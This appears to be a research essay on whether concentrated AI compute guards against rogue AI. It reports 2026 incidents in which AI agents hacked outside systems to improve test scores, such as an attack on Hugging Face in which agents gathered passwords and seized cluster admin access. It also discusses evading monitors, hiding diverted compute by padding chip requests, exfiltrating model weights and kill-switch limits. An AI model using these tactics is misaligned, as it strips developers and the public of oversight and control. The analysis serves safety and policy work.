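| Website with a fictional target's name | OpenAI | Irregular's | A hidden flag | Not public |
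| 19 actions in AISI's tests | Anthropic (17), OpenAI (2) | AISI's | Success on a hacking challenge | AISI, about three days |
| Messages on public wikis | OpenAI | Probably OpenAI's | Better results on research tasks | Independent researchers, months |
| RubyGems attack | OpenAI | Probably OpenAI's | Not clear | Independent researchers publicly, about four months |

### How representative the cases are

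Every model in the table came from a leading developer, though the machines involved are more evenly divided between developers and testers. This seems like good evidence for the inside view, at least on where the models come from, but the nine cases overlap too much to count as separate observations.

Four of the nine rows involve Irregular's test environments, so one small company's network settings may explain a large part of the record. Anthropic searched its transcripts because OpenAI had published its own incident, and Google learned of Gemini's break-ins in the same month. Several cases from January to May therefore came to light between July and September, which could also make a steady problem look sudden.

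Hacking tests run with safeguards switched off are heavily over-represented among the recorded cases. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the company's own tests and AISI's both deliberately ran without the usual protections against hacking. Testers ask a model to attack something, often give it an extremely hard task, and let it try for hours or days, a combination that is rare in ordinary use.

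After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model would break into surrounding systems while working on ExploitGym. Giving the model the software and standing instructions that OpenAI uses for its customers could cut that rate by more than a factor of 100. This gives some support to the row in the earlier illustration where copies are 100 times more likely to go rogue before release. But OpenAI measured only one kind of misbehaviour in a hacking test, and most internal use is less extreme.

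The share of runs that went wrong also varies widely between organisations. Agents took unsanctioned actions in about 8% of AISI's runs. Anthropic's first search found that Claude broke into real systems in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. AISI gave all its agents internet access and counted a wider range of actions, whereas Anthropic's total covers runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, whether or not it did. Neither figure can be used as the general rate at which AI agents go wrong.

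The most serious problem is the lack of cases from outside the large developers. Developers keep transcripts of what their agents do and have the staff and computing power to search them. When Claude broke into companies that didn't notice, those transcripts were the only reason anyone found out. Someone running an open-weight model on a rented server may keep no transcripts and has little reason to publish an embarrassing one. Even a victim that notices an attack may not be able to tell a rogue agent from an ordinary criminal using AI. Hugging Face knew it had been hacked, but needed evidence from OpenAI to establish whose agents were responsible.

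Capable models were available outside the leading developers. In late July, Willison judged that Kimi K3, an open-weight model, could compete with the best closed ones. Anyone with enough chips could run it for days on a difficult task, with no safeguards and an open internet connection, which are much the same conditions as in AISI's tests.

The absence of outside cases from the table is weak evidence about small incidents and somewhat better evidence about large ones. If each case involving an open-weight model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of entering the public record as a rogue AI, and none had appeared, one could be 95% confident only that there had been fewer than about 3,000 such cases. The true chance could be higher, and it would surely be higher for a large attack. Hugging Face noticed an attack by hundreds of agents within days, and a similar attack by an open-weight model would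 probably also have made the news.

Developers' disclosures are incomplete too. Until September, Google was one of the few leading labs that had not reported a lapse of this kind, although it had known about one since July, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). OpenAI had not told the public about the wikis or RubyGems before independent researchers did. These gaps hide cases that began inside, so they work against the bias that hides outside cases. Their effect is probably smaller, since journalists, researchers and regulators are now watching a few well-known companies closely and nobody is watching most rented servers.

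### Whether cheating counts as going rogue

Nearly all of these agents were trying to finish a task somebody had given them. Several were clearly out of their operators' control. At Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI did not know for more than a week what its agents were doing. It is harder to say that their aims were unapproved, because the operators had approved of the agents' final aim, which was to do well on the test.

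Anthropic found no sign in its four cases of a goal beyond the assigned exercise, coordination between agents, or attempts to avoid oversight. Its models' mistakes were also partly excusable, because Anthropic had wrongly told them that everything was simulated. Opus 4.7 went ahead with an attack much less often when Anthropic gave it more clues that the attack was unauthorised. Gemini stopped by itself. These cases look more like accidents made worse by bad judgement than a machine turning against its operators, although Mythos 5's persistence is harder to excuse.

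The Hugging Face agents had less excuse, because they had been instructed to use only the intended weakness and their reasoning showed that they knew the attack was outside the task and unethical. Some refused to take part for that reason, but over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack joined in.

According to OpenAI, some agents also stopped considering what would help with their own tasks and began collecting passwords, access and information that might be useful to the group. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then did it after another agent told it to go ahead. This change in aims resembles the step in *AI 2027* where a model comes to seek information and resources for their own sake. In the scenario, training produces the change over months, whereas among these agents it came partly from messages they exchanged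 over a few days. The most active coordinator also lost interest in Hugging Face when the attack no longer seemed likely to help with the scorer.

It seems reasonable to call the Hugging Face agents rogue, and probably the AISI agent that invented supporters. They adopted plans that their operators had not approved and would have forbidden, and carried them out beyond their operators' control. It would be an exaggeration to call Gemini rogue for guessing a password during a hacking exercise and then stopping. The long-running OpenAI model is a borderline case because it knowingly broke through a restriction, but only to publish the work it had been assigned.

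None of these agents appears to have been scheming, that is, hiding lasting aims of its own from its developer. That makes them less frightening, because an agent trying to get a good score has no obvious reason to continue once the test is over. But it can still do a lot of harm before then, and more computing power may help it get the score.

The largest known rogue AI incident began inside a leading developer, on a model that outsiders could not use, if cheating on this scale counts as going rogue. The table contains no confirmed case of a system with hostile aims of its own. If only such a system counts, the recorded incidents are evidence about how well developers and testers can control their agents, but only indirect evidence about where a rogue AI would first appear.

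## How much computing power a rogue could command from inside

A rogue AI inside a large compute holder commands only the compute it can use for its own purposes before its operators stop it, which may be a tiny part of the fleet it runs on. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran inside OpenAI, but each began with only the budget of its own test run. Starting inside cancels the defenders' advantage only if the rogue gets a large part of the fleet.

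### From a foothold to a data centre

In *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, Shlegeris described rogue deployments with very different amounts of computing power. At the low end, a model is allowed to use 100 GPU-hours for a training job and uses some of them to run unauthorised agents. At the high end, the model has compromised a data centre so thoroughly that it can use most of the chips without the staff noticing. At New Carlisle, most of the chips would amount to more than 345,000 H100-equivalents.

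Shlegeris thought many plausible catastrophes would begin near the low end, with as little as ten GPUs for one hour. At the speed per chip in Wijk's example, ten H100s would generate about 3.4 million tokens in an hour, enough for about 19 agents at 50 tokens a second each. (The model would have to be smaller than Wijk's, which has ten trillion parameters and would not fit on ten H100s.) If an action takes 1,000 tokens, the agents could take about 3,400 actions in total. They could use all of these actions to look for a way to keep running, though they could hardly take over the world in an hour.

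The agents' chances of securing a longer-lasting deployment depend on how closely anyone monitors them. Suppose each action has a probability *s* of securing one and a probability *c* of giving the agents away. If they can keep trying, their chance of succeeding before they are discovered is *s*/(*s* + *c*). With *s* at one in 1,000 and *c* at one in 100, that is about 9%. If nobody is monitoring them and *c* falls to one in 10,000, it is about 91%. These numbers are invented, and the odds would not stay constant, because real agents would probably try the easiest routes first. Still, an hour without monitoring could help a rogue more than a few hundred extra chips.

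Something like this happened at OpenAI on 19 July, when agents that had started with ordinary test budgets gained administrator access to a research cluster. They were trying to get a better test score and were probably not seeking the chips themselves. A model seeking chips would have been well placed to take some.

### Diverting 1% or 50%

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a holder owns 20% of the world's AI compute, a leading developer uses half of that, and a rogue AI diverts a fraction *x* of what the developer uses. The rogue's share of the world's AI compute is then 0.20 × 0.50 × *x*, which is 0.1% if it diverts 1% of the developer's compute and 5% if it diverts 50%.

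For comparison, suppose an outside rogue has rented or stolen 5,000 H100s. That is a generous assumption, since renting them would cost about $44 million a year at Segerie's price of $1 an hour per GPU. The table uses the world total of 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

| Rogue | H100-equivalents | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Outside, with 5,000 H100s | 5,000 | 0.025% |
| Inside, diverting 0.25% of the developer's compute | 5,000 | 0.025% |
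| Inside, diverting 1% | 20,000 | 0.1% |
| Inside, diverting 10% | 200,000 | 1% |
| Inside, diverting 50% | 1,000,000 | 5% |

A rogue AI inside the developer would need to divert only 0.25% of the developer's compute to match the outside rogue. With 1%, it would have four times as much as the outside rogue, enough to run about 37,500 agents at the speeds in Wijk's example. With 50%, it would have 200 times as much.

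The hypothetical holder is similar to Google, where Google DeepMind was using the equivalent of about 8% of the world total by Epoch AI's median estimate. One per cent of the compute in use at each of the five leading developers ranges from about 6,000 H100-equivalents at SpaceXAI to about 17,000 at OpenAI, so a rogue with that share inside any of them would have more compute than the outside rogue.

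The inside rogue would also keep pace with growth more easily. If the world's stock tripled in a year, the share held by an outside rogue that stayed at 5,000 chips would fall to about 0.008%. If the developer grew as fast as the world's stock, a rogue that kept diverting 1% of the developer's compute would maintain its 0.1% share, because the developer would buy the new chips.

It is hard to believe that a rogue in hiding could take half of a company's compute without being noticed. At OpenAI, it would have to stop nearly all of the company's research or cut off about a billion users. It could keep that much only if the company could no longer stop it, or if the chips still seemed to be doing the company's work. Agent-4 in *AI 2027* is roughly in the second situation.

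Taking 1% is much easier to imagine. In July, OpenAI overlooked one version of its misbehaving model for several days because it got so little traffic. But these companies are short of chips, so somebody is usually waiting to use any that go missing. According to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth, but its revenue and usage grew at a rate of 80-fold a year in early 2026. Its chief executive, Amodei, said this had caused "difficulties with compute".

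### What METR found at four companies

The best evidence on how far a rogue could have got inside a real developer is METR's assessment for February and March 2026, for which the four companies gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that agents could plausibly start a minimal rogue deployment, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation by the company or make one that would withstand a high-priority effort to shut it down.

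A few stolen GPU-hours would fit the first part, and half of a developer's fleet would clearly fit the second. It is harder to say where 20,000 chips would fall. The reassuring second part also depends on somebody starting an investigation, which took much longer than it should have at OpenAI.

To test how hard it would be for a misbehaving model to evade monitoring, METR had one of its researchers play the part of such a model inside Anthropic for several weeks. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort, but had been able to plan in private. METR thought the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. The best models of the time needed to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, so METR concluded that evading the monitors would be very difficult for them.

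The motive METR found was also limited. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. An agent trying only to finish its task might take a few hundred chips for a day, but it has little use for half a data centre.

METR warned that all this could change within months, and about nine months have passed since the period it studied. Its more recent reviews have been narrower. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. It covered only Anthropic and relied entirely on the company's own internal report from August. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) judged that current AIs still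 seemed relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers, since the recent incidents had left plenty of evidence in logs and written reasoning. Rein worried that such evidence helps only while the agents can't tamper with the systems that record it.

The OpenAI incident is the closest thing to a later test of METR's conclusion, and it fits both parts fairly well. The agents got far beyond a minimal operation while nobody was seriously investigating. Once OpenAI investigated, it linked them to the Hugging Face attack within a day and stopped all use of the main model within a week. The test is imperfect because OpenAI had authorised the runs and the agents were trying to pass an exam, not survive a shutdown. A model that expected an investigation might have prepared for it.

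### Stopping a rogue inside and outside

The defenders' greatest advantage against a rogue AI inside a large compute holder is that they know where the machines are, so they could shut down a whole data centre without first finding the rogue copies in it. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Michael Vermeer of RAND, a research organisation, similarly told Hall that a local cutoff was probably trivial to build ("You literally unplug a cable") and a global one almost impossible.

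A developer also has records of what its agents do and which projects its chips are working on. OpenAI, for example, could calculate afterwards how many chips had moved away from Astra-class experiments in a week. A rogue that took chips from other projects would leave a gap in such records. The rogue would be safer requesting more chips than its approved projects needed. If agents padded their requests by a tenth across a tenth of the developer's work, they would control just under 1% of its compute, and every chip would appear to be in use on an approved project.

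A rogue's main advantage inside a developer is the cover its assigned work provides. An agent that runs experiments has legitimate reasons to start new jobs, read other people's code and work on machines that hold model weights. An outsider doing the same things would look like an intruder. The developer has to distinguish one rogue agent from thousands of honest copies of the same model, and some of those copies may be doing the monitoring.

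The cost of stopping everything also helps the rogue, because it discourages a company from doing so. Anthropic's revenue was running at nearly $45 billion a year by May, according to Epoch AI, or about $120 million a day. Losing a day's revenue would be a small price for preventing a catastrophe, but most alarms will be false. If one in 100 were real and the company stopped for a day each time, it would lose about $12 billion for every real case it caught. Vermeer told Hall that companies' incentives are "just not aligned" with using a kill switch, even where one would be easy to build.

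Companies will therefore usually try something narrower first. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji explain in *AI Kill Switches* (2026) that an operator can disconnect anything from a single chip to a whole data centre, and that broader cuts tend to do more collateral damage. A narrow cut may miss some copies, as OpenAI's first one did, and it may also be slow. In a case Rein cites, OpenAI's monitoring flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI did not kill the run for another two and a half hours.

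*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) arranges the possible responses in six steps, from the most precise to the least. The first two columns below follow that list. The comparison between inside and outside is partly inference.

| Step | Who can take it | Rogue on the developer's machines | Rogue on scattered outside machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice it | Developer, or whoever runs the model | Logs exist, but the agents may hide their work | Often nobody is looking |
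| Disconnect it or cancel its passwords | Developer, cloud company | Quick, unless it has passwords nobody knows about | Each host has to act separately |
| Stop the model | Developer | Reaches every copy the developer can find | Doesn't reach the copies |
| Shut down the building | Data-centre operator | Works, at great cost | Works only where investigators have found the machines |
| Force network companies to cut it off | Network companies, data-centre operator | One missed connection is a problem | The same, at every site |
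| Cut power from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power may keep the chips running | The same, and some machines may be abroad |

Defenders are better placed in the inside column at almost every step, provided that the developer or data-centre operator wants to act and still can. A cooperative operator can switch off its own generators, so the weakness of the last step matters little. Colgan and colleagues consider what happens if the companies don't act. They find that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut the power quickly, and that the realistic way to compel a shutdown is through the courts. PJM, the country's biggest grid operator, has said it lacks the authority to curtail power to data centres, according to a Reuters report quoted on Slashdot. A 2025 Texas law lets power companies cut off data centres, as The Spokesman-Review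 reported, but it is meant for electricity shortages.

If each of the six protective steps failed independently one time in ten, all six would fail together only once in a million. Colgan and colleagues argue, however, that a capable AI would make the failures happen together, by deceiving or coercing the people who could order a shutdown, feeding them false monitoring data, or compromising the systems that would carry out the order. A rogue AI inside a large compute holder would probably be better placed to do this than one outside, because it may already work with those people and systems.

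Mark Nitzberg, who directs a centre for AI safety research at Berkeley, suggested to Hall that every data-centre chip could require a signal from the authorities each minute and stop if none came. This would work against rogues both inside and outside the largest compute holders, and would be especially useful against stolen chips. It would presumably do nothing about the millions of chips companies have already installed, and the rogue might find a way to send the signal itself.

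### When the owner and the tenant are different companies

If Google DeepMind lost control of a model in one of Google's own data centres, one company could take the first four steps. When the developer is a tenant, as OpenAI and Anthropic are, the ability to stop a rogue is divided between the tenant and the data centre's owner. The tenant can usually stop its own software everywhere, while the owner can turn off the building but may not know which of the thousands of jobs inside is the dangerous one. Feldgoise and colleagues note that the organisation with technical control over a kill switch may be neither the AI's developer nor its owner.

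Each owner can also shut off only its own part of the fleet. If a rogue compromised OpenAI's own controls, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave would all have to act, and if one hesitated, the rogue might keep hundreds of thousands of chips. But splitting a fleet between owners has an advantage, because a rogue that controlled one company's data centres would not automatically control the others, unless it had taken over the tenant's accounts at all of them.

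Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1 from SpaceX, the parent of its rival SpaceXAI, is the clearest public example of how unsettled the terms for taking back rented compute are. Fortune (2026) reported that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said the company "reserves the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. SpaceX left this out of its press release. According to The Standard's *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic*, SpaceX's regulatory filing lets either side end the agreements with 90 days' notice, but Musk described a 180-day lease with a 90-day notice period after that.

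Ninety days is too long to wait in an emergency. OpenAI's agents took three days to go from reaching the internet to working inside Hugging Face's systems. A right to reclaim the machines immediately would be much more useful, but SpaceX would hold it, and SpaceX competes with Anthropic. SpaceX would gain from interrupting Anthropic's business but lose about $1.25 billion a month in rent, so it has reasons both to act too early and to wait too long. Anthropic would have good reason to want a neutral party to decide what counts as harm to humanity.

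The gap is wider when a third company runs the model. Colgan and colleagues imagine a medium-sized firm that licenses a frontier model's weights, adapts them for commercial hacking and runs the resulting agent in rented space at a data centre. The original developer has no control over the adapted agent. The agent gets into a few hundred organisations and creates new passwords for itself under the firm's verified billing account, while the firm sees only the agent's false logs. The data centre's operator sees a customer who pays the bills. Nobody has both the knowledge and the power to stop the agent until the harm becomes obvious.

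The AI Kill Switch Act, which US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*, 2026). The bill was still in committee in mid-September. Frazier (2026) argues in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains dangerously unclear who would give such an order, what it would shut off and when it would be justified.

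Placing the duty on developers makes sense for a rogue that starts inside, because a developer can stop its own model at all its rented sites at once. This is less useful if the rogue has compromised the developer's own systems. The sites' owners would then need the authority to act without the developer's agreement, and preferably some practice in doing so.

### Starting inside and moving out

A rogue could begin inside a developer and then leave, which would make it much more secure. The developer would no longer be able to shut down every copy itself, and investigators would have to find the machines before anyone could turn them off. Colgan and colleagues point out that the sites that could host a runaway system are smaller, more numerous and less visible than the sites that could have produced it. Some are in other countries. The rogue could also retrain itself without the developer's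 approval, if it had the resources.

A rogue that left the developer would lose most of its compute. If it had diverted 20,000 chips and then moved to something like Wijk's 160 H100s, it would have less than 1% of what it had before. It would also have to pay for those chips, and earning money while hiding would be difficult. It would lose access to the developer's research and the chance to influence the next model, which may matter more to a patient rogue than the chips. And if the developer found out, it could study its own copy of the weights to learn how the rogue was likely to behave.

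Getting out may also be the riskiest part. If each of the ten trillion numbers in Wijk's example takes up one byte, the weights come to ten terabytes. OpenAI took roughly 11 days to start a serious investigation after its agents regained internet access. Sending the weights out over that period would need a steady 84 megabits per second, about the speed of a home broadband connection. If the developer stopped the transfer in under three hours, as in the case Rein cites, the rogue would need around eight gigabits per second to finish in time, which would be much more conspicuous. Limiting uploads, as Shlegeris suggests, would help even if detection was slow, because at 100 gigabytes a day the weights would take 100 days to send.

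A rogue AI can do a lot of harm outside the company running it without moving its weights. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran inference on chips that OpenAI was using, so they could act outside the company but still depended on its computing power. When a large share of them stopped at once, the main part of the attack ended. An agent that copied only its character and instructions to outside machines, as in *Personality Self-Replicators*, would likewise depend on somebody else's model.

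A rogue that could get its weights out might keep one copy outside while it continued to work inside, where the chips are. Shutting down the data centre would then remove nearly all of its compute, but the outside copy would survive. Sending out that copy would risk alerting the developer, so doing so makes most sense for a rogue that expects to be discovered soon. A rogue that the developer trusts, and that expects to help train the next model, has much more to lose by trying.

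## Whether concentrated computing power still protects

Concentrating computing power protects people from a rogue AI if the companies with the most compute are the least likely to produce one, but it puts more compute within the rogue AI's reach if those companies are the most likely to.

### When size and risk go together

Suppose that *n* holders have all the world's AI compute. Holder *i* has a share *sᵢ*, and *hᵢ* is the chance that a rogue arises there in a given year. The shares add up to 1, so their average is 1/*n*. Call the average chance *H*. The expected share of compute held where rogues arise is Σ*hᵢsᵢ*, the sum of each holder's chance times its share. For example, a holder with 20% of the compute and a 5% chance of a rogue adds one percentage point.

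Covariance measures whether two quantities tend to be high in the same places. The covariance of chance and share is the average, over all the holders, of (*hᵢ* − *H*)(*sᵢ* − 1/*n*). Multiplying by *n* turns the average into a sum, which expands to

*n* × cov(*h*, *s*) = Σ*hᵢsᵢ* − *H*Σ*sᵢ* − (1/*n*)Σ*hᵢ* + *H*

The shares sum to 1 and the chances sum to *nH*, so the last three terms come to −*H* − *H* + *H*, or −*H*. Rearranging gives

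Σ*hᵢsᵢ* = *H* + *n* × cov(*h*, *s*)

If chance and share are unrelated, their covariance is zero and the expected share equals the average chance, however unequal the holders' shares are. The expected share is higher than the average chance if the covariance is positive and lower if it is negative.

The expected share counts all of the affected holder's compute, so it is an upper limit on what a rogue would initially control. A rogue that diverted only 1% of that compute would control a hundredth of the share. A rogue that later broke into other holders could exceed the limit.

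Now suppose there are 25 holders. The five largest have 25%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 10% of the compute, and the other twenty have 1% each. The chances below are invented.

| Chance of a rogue in a year | Average chance | Expected share where rogues arise | *n* × covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% at every holder | 1% | 1% | 0 |
| 5% at the three largest, 0.5% elsewhere | 1.04% | 3.2% | +2.16 points |
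| 0.5% at the five largest, 5% elsewhere | 4.1% | 1.4% | −2.7 points |

If all 25 holders were the same size, the expected share would equal the average chance in every row. Concentration therefore makes no difference in row 1, roughly triples the expected share in row 2, and cuts it to about a third in row 3.

The expected number of rogues, *nH*, is about one every four years in the second row and one a year in the third. Even so, the expected share is more than twice as high in the second row.

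People who expect a rogue AI to start on rented servers that nobody watches think the covariance is negative, as in the third row, while those who expect it to start as a frontier model inside its developer think it is positive. The recorded cases from 2026 point towards a positive covariance, though cases outside developers are much less likely to be discovered.

The covariance is probably smaller than in the second row, because leading developers have less compute than the largest owners. By Epoch AI's median estimates, the five leading developers used only about 30% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while the three largest holders in the example have 60%. With a 5% chance at each of the five developers and 0.5% at each of twenty other holders, the expected share would be about 1.9%, against an average chance of 1.4%. The covariance would still be positive, but concentration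 would add only about half a percentage point.

Risk may also rise with size simply because larger holders have more chips. If every chip in use were equally likely to be where a rogue arises, a holder's chance would be proportional to its share, and the expected share would be proportional to Σ*sᵢ*², the Herfindahl–Hirschman index that competition authorities use to measure market concentration. The index is 0.147 for the 25 holders, compared with 0.04 for 25 equal ones. With the average chance at 1.04% again, the expected share would be about 3.8%. Size alone could therefore produce a positive covariance, even if large companies were no more careless with each chip than small ones.

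With a 1% chance of a rogue at every holder, the expected share of compute under rogue control is 1% whether or not the holders are equal, but concentration increases the most that a single rogue could control. A rogue at one of 25 equal holders could control at most 4% of the world's compute, which leaves everyone else a lead of 24 to one. In the concentrated example, everyone else would have a lead of 99 to one over a rogue at a small holder, but only three to one over a rogue that took over everything at the largest. Suppose defenders needed a lead of ten to one to be safe, in the sense of Barak's ratio. If the holders were equal, no single rogue could reduce the lead below that. In the concentrated example, a rogue at any of the five largest holders could, and if the chances are independent, there is a 4.9% chance each year that at least one arises there.

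### What counts as a reserve

Even if a rogue AI took over the largest holder completely, the other holders in the example would still have 75% of the compute. However, some of their chips may be running the same model. They would still own those chips, but they would have to decide whether to trust the model.

Suppose the second and third largest holders each use half their chips to run the model that went rogue at the largest. Another 17.5% of the world's compute is then suspect, and 57.5% is not. The defenders' lead falls from 3:1 to 2.3:1, and it would fall to less than 1.4:1 if the suspect copies joined the rogue. If the defenders could redirect only a tenth of the unaffected compute at short notice, they would have 5.75% of the world's total. That might be plenty against a rogue that had diverted 1% of one company's chips, but it would be far too little against one that had taken over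 the largest holder.

Owners could also stop the suspect copies and load a different model onto the same chips. The overlap is therefore mostly a problem in the first hours or days, when nobody knows which models are affected. The problem would last longer if the defenders had no other model they trusted.

### One model at several companies

The overlap has grown quickly in 2026. Until April, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft required developers to use Microsoft's Azure cloud for most OpenAI services. A day after the two companies announced a revised agreement, Amazon began offering GPT-5.4 in preview (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers*). By late September, both clouds were selling GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's strongest models. Amazon Web Services (AWS) put it on general sale on 8 September (AWS, 2026, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on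 Amazon Bedrock*), and Microsoft was promoting it for business agents two weeks later (Moneypenny, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra, Sol, and Luna for production AI agents in Microsoft Foundry*).

A cloud company can sell a model without running it, so a list of models for sale overstates the overlap. But OpenAI's models run on Amazon's machines when customers use them through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models. Amazon said so when it launched two versions of GPT-5.6 in India. It also describes a newer service in which agents built on OpenAI's models run entirely inside its cloud.

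Anthropic's models are a more complicated case. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list Claude Fable 5.2 as generally available from 9 November, and Google Cloud says elsewhere that its platform supplies and manages the computing capacity for Claude. Microsoft began selling Fable 5.2 on the same day, but Microsoft (2026) lists it as "Hosted on Anthropic". Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* says customers can run some Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models on Azure's machines, while the others run only on Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic rents nearly all of that infrastructure, so the chips probably belong to Amazon, Google or another cloud company.

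| Model | Companies that sell it | Whose machines run it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft | OpenAI's rented fleet, Amazon's, and presumably Microsoft's |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft | Anthropic's rented fleet and Google's |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic, Microsoft | Anthropic's rented fleet and Microsoft's |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Google, Oracle | Presumably only Google's |

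The last row includes Oracle because it offers its customers Gemini models. Oracle (2026) says developers get them through an integration with Google's platform, so a rogue Gemini model would probably not already be running in Oracle's data centres. The table leaves out other sellers, such as AWS, which was offering the previous version of Fable in September.

Two models with different names may also share one underlying model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that Fable and Mythos do, with stronger safeguards against misuse on Fable. Those safeguards are meant to stop dangerous requests from users. A fault in the underlying model's own aims would presumably be in both, so a company that stopped trusting Mythos because of such a fault would gain nothing by switching to Fable.

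A rogue could also spread more easily if its model already runs on many kinds of chip. Anthropic trains and runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, according to a company statement quoted in MPT Solutions' *Renting Compute From Three Clouds Is the Default Now*. Software written for one of these chips usually needs a lot of work to run well on another. Anthropic has already done that work for Claude, so different hardware would do little to protect other compute holders from a rogue Claude model.

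It also matters who operates the copies. The Claude models on Azure run on Microsoft's machines, but Anthropic operates the service. Alongside Bedrock, AWS also sells Claude through a platform that Anthropic operates outside AWS's security boundary (AWS, 2026). If Anthropic is still in control, it can stop those copies itself. If a rogue AI had taken over Anthropic's control systems, it might be able to reach those copies too. Copies that a cloud company operates would be harder to reach that way, though they would have the same weights and perhaps the same fault.

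All of this applies to released models. If the rogue AI were an unreleased model, less of the world's compute would be running it, but defenders would face a newer model than the ones on sale. They also couldn't be sure they could trust the developer's earlier models, since those came from similar training.

### Whether another developer's model would be safe

If Anthropic's newest model went rogue, Google could fall back on Gemini, which has different weights and was trained differently. These differences make a shared fault less likely but don't rule it out. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) points out that the theoretical reasons for misalignment, such as rewards that don't quite match what developers want, are not specific to one company's training methods. It proposes that when another company's model turns out to be badly misaligned, developers explain why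 they don't expect the same from their own.

Suppose two developers' models each have a 5% chance of going rogue in a year. If the two risks are independent, the chance that both go rogue in the same year is 0.25%. If one model going rogue means a 50% chance that the other does too, because both developers made the same mistake, the chance is 2.5%, ten times as high. The expected share in the formula is the same in both cases, because it depends only on each holder's own chance, but the reserve is much less reliable in the second.

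The break-ins of 2026 involved models from four developers, which suggests that reckless pursuit of a task is a common fault. They are much weaker evidence that hostile aims would also be common. A defender might reasonably use a slightly reckless model against a hostile one, as armies use soldiers who sometimes disobey orders.

A different model is also useful only if the defenders can switch to it quickly. A company that relied on one developer would have to set up the alternative during the emergency. Google is well placed to switch because its platform already offers its own Gemini 4 models alongside Claude, Meta's Muse models and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A cloud company that runs several developers' models could also compare the models' assessments of the same suspicious activity.

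### Whether concentration makes guarding easier

One argument for concentration is that it leaves fewer sites to guard. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that a large AI data centre is hard to hide because it can cost several billion dollars and needs permits and a lot of electricity. Because chips are physical objects, their owners can keep people from using them. If a few companies hold most of the chips, a government can reach most of the world's compute by dealing with those companies, whereas it might never find a rogue AI on scattered servers.

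Guarding a data centre doesn't control how its computers are used, though. The same 2024 paper says that finding a data centre is not enough to identify the models running there. The owners would have to monitor how customers use their computers, distinguish AI work from other work and report what they found, all of which raises privacy problems.

Having fewer holders also makes failures rarer but larger. If 25 equal holders each have a 1% annual chance of a rogue AI, the expected number of rogues is 0.25 a year, and each could reach at most 4% of the compute. With five equal holders and the same 1% chance, the expected number is 0.05 a year, and each could reach up to 20%. In both cases, the expected share of compute within a rogue's reach is at most 1% a year.

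Whether that is an improvement depends on what makes a rogue AI dangerous. Segerie worried that a single surviving rogue might multiply until nobody could remove it, in which case having a fifth as many rogues is a large gain. Barak thinks the danger depends on relative power. If so, one rogue with access to 20% of the compute could be worse than five with access to 4% each, especially if the five didn't co-operate.

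Large companies can also afford better security. Suppose every holder spends $100 a year per H100-equivalent on it. With a world total of 20 million, the largest holder in the example would spend $500 million a year, a holder with 1% would spend $20 million, and someone renting 160 H100s would spend $16,000. Many security costs, such as writing good monitoring software, barely depend on the number of chips, so the largest holder would get more protection for the same spending per chip.

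However, much of that money is spent on keeping outsiders out, and a model working inside the company is already past those defences. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) treats misaligned AI as an insider threat. It cites the FBI's accounts of Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, and Ana Montes, a military intelligence analyst who spied for Cuba. Both worked for organisations with very large security budgets, yet each spied for more than a decade. An AI agent may be easier to watch than a human spy, since its developer can record every action it takes. But even a rich developer may not be watching, as in the Hugging Face case.

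A large holder's better security also has to offset its greater compute. In the last row of the table of worked cases, the largest holder is ten times less likely than a small one to produce a rogue, but it has 25 times as much compute. It therefore adds 0.125 percentage points to the expected share, while each small holder adds 0.05. To add no more than a small holder does, it would have to be 25 times less likely to produce a rogue.

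A positive covariance is not by itself a reason to break up the largest holders. If frontier development were split among 25 equal companies, each might guard its models worse than the largest do now, and all of them would be racing each other. Because the companies would be equal, the expected share would equal the new average chance. Nobody knows the real figures, but if that chance were above 3.2%, the split would be worse than the second row of the table, where the three largest holders each have a 5% chance.

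Perhaps the best argument for concentrating computing power is that it makes outside inspection easier. At the pace of METR's 11-week study of Anthropic, one team could study all five leading developers in about a year, but would need more than five years to study 25 companies. Inspectors who visit the same few companies repeatedly would also learn what normal use looks like and might notice when it changed.

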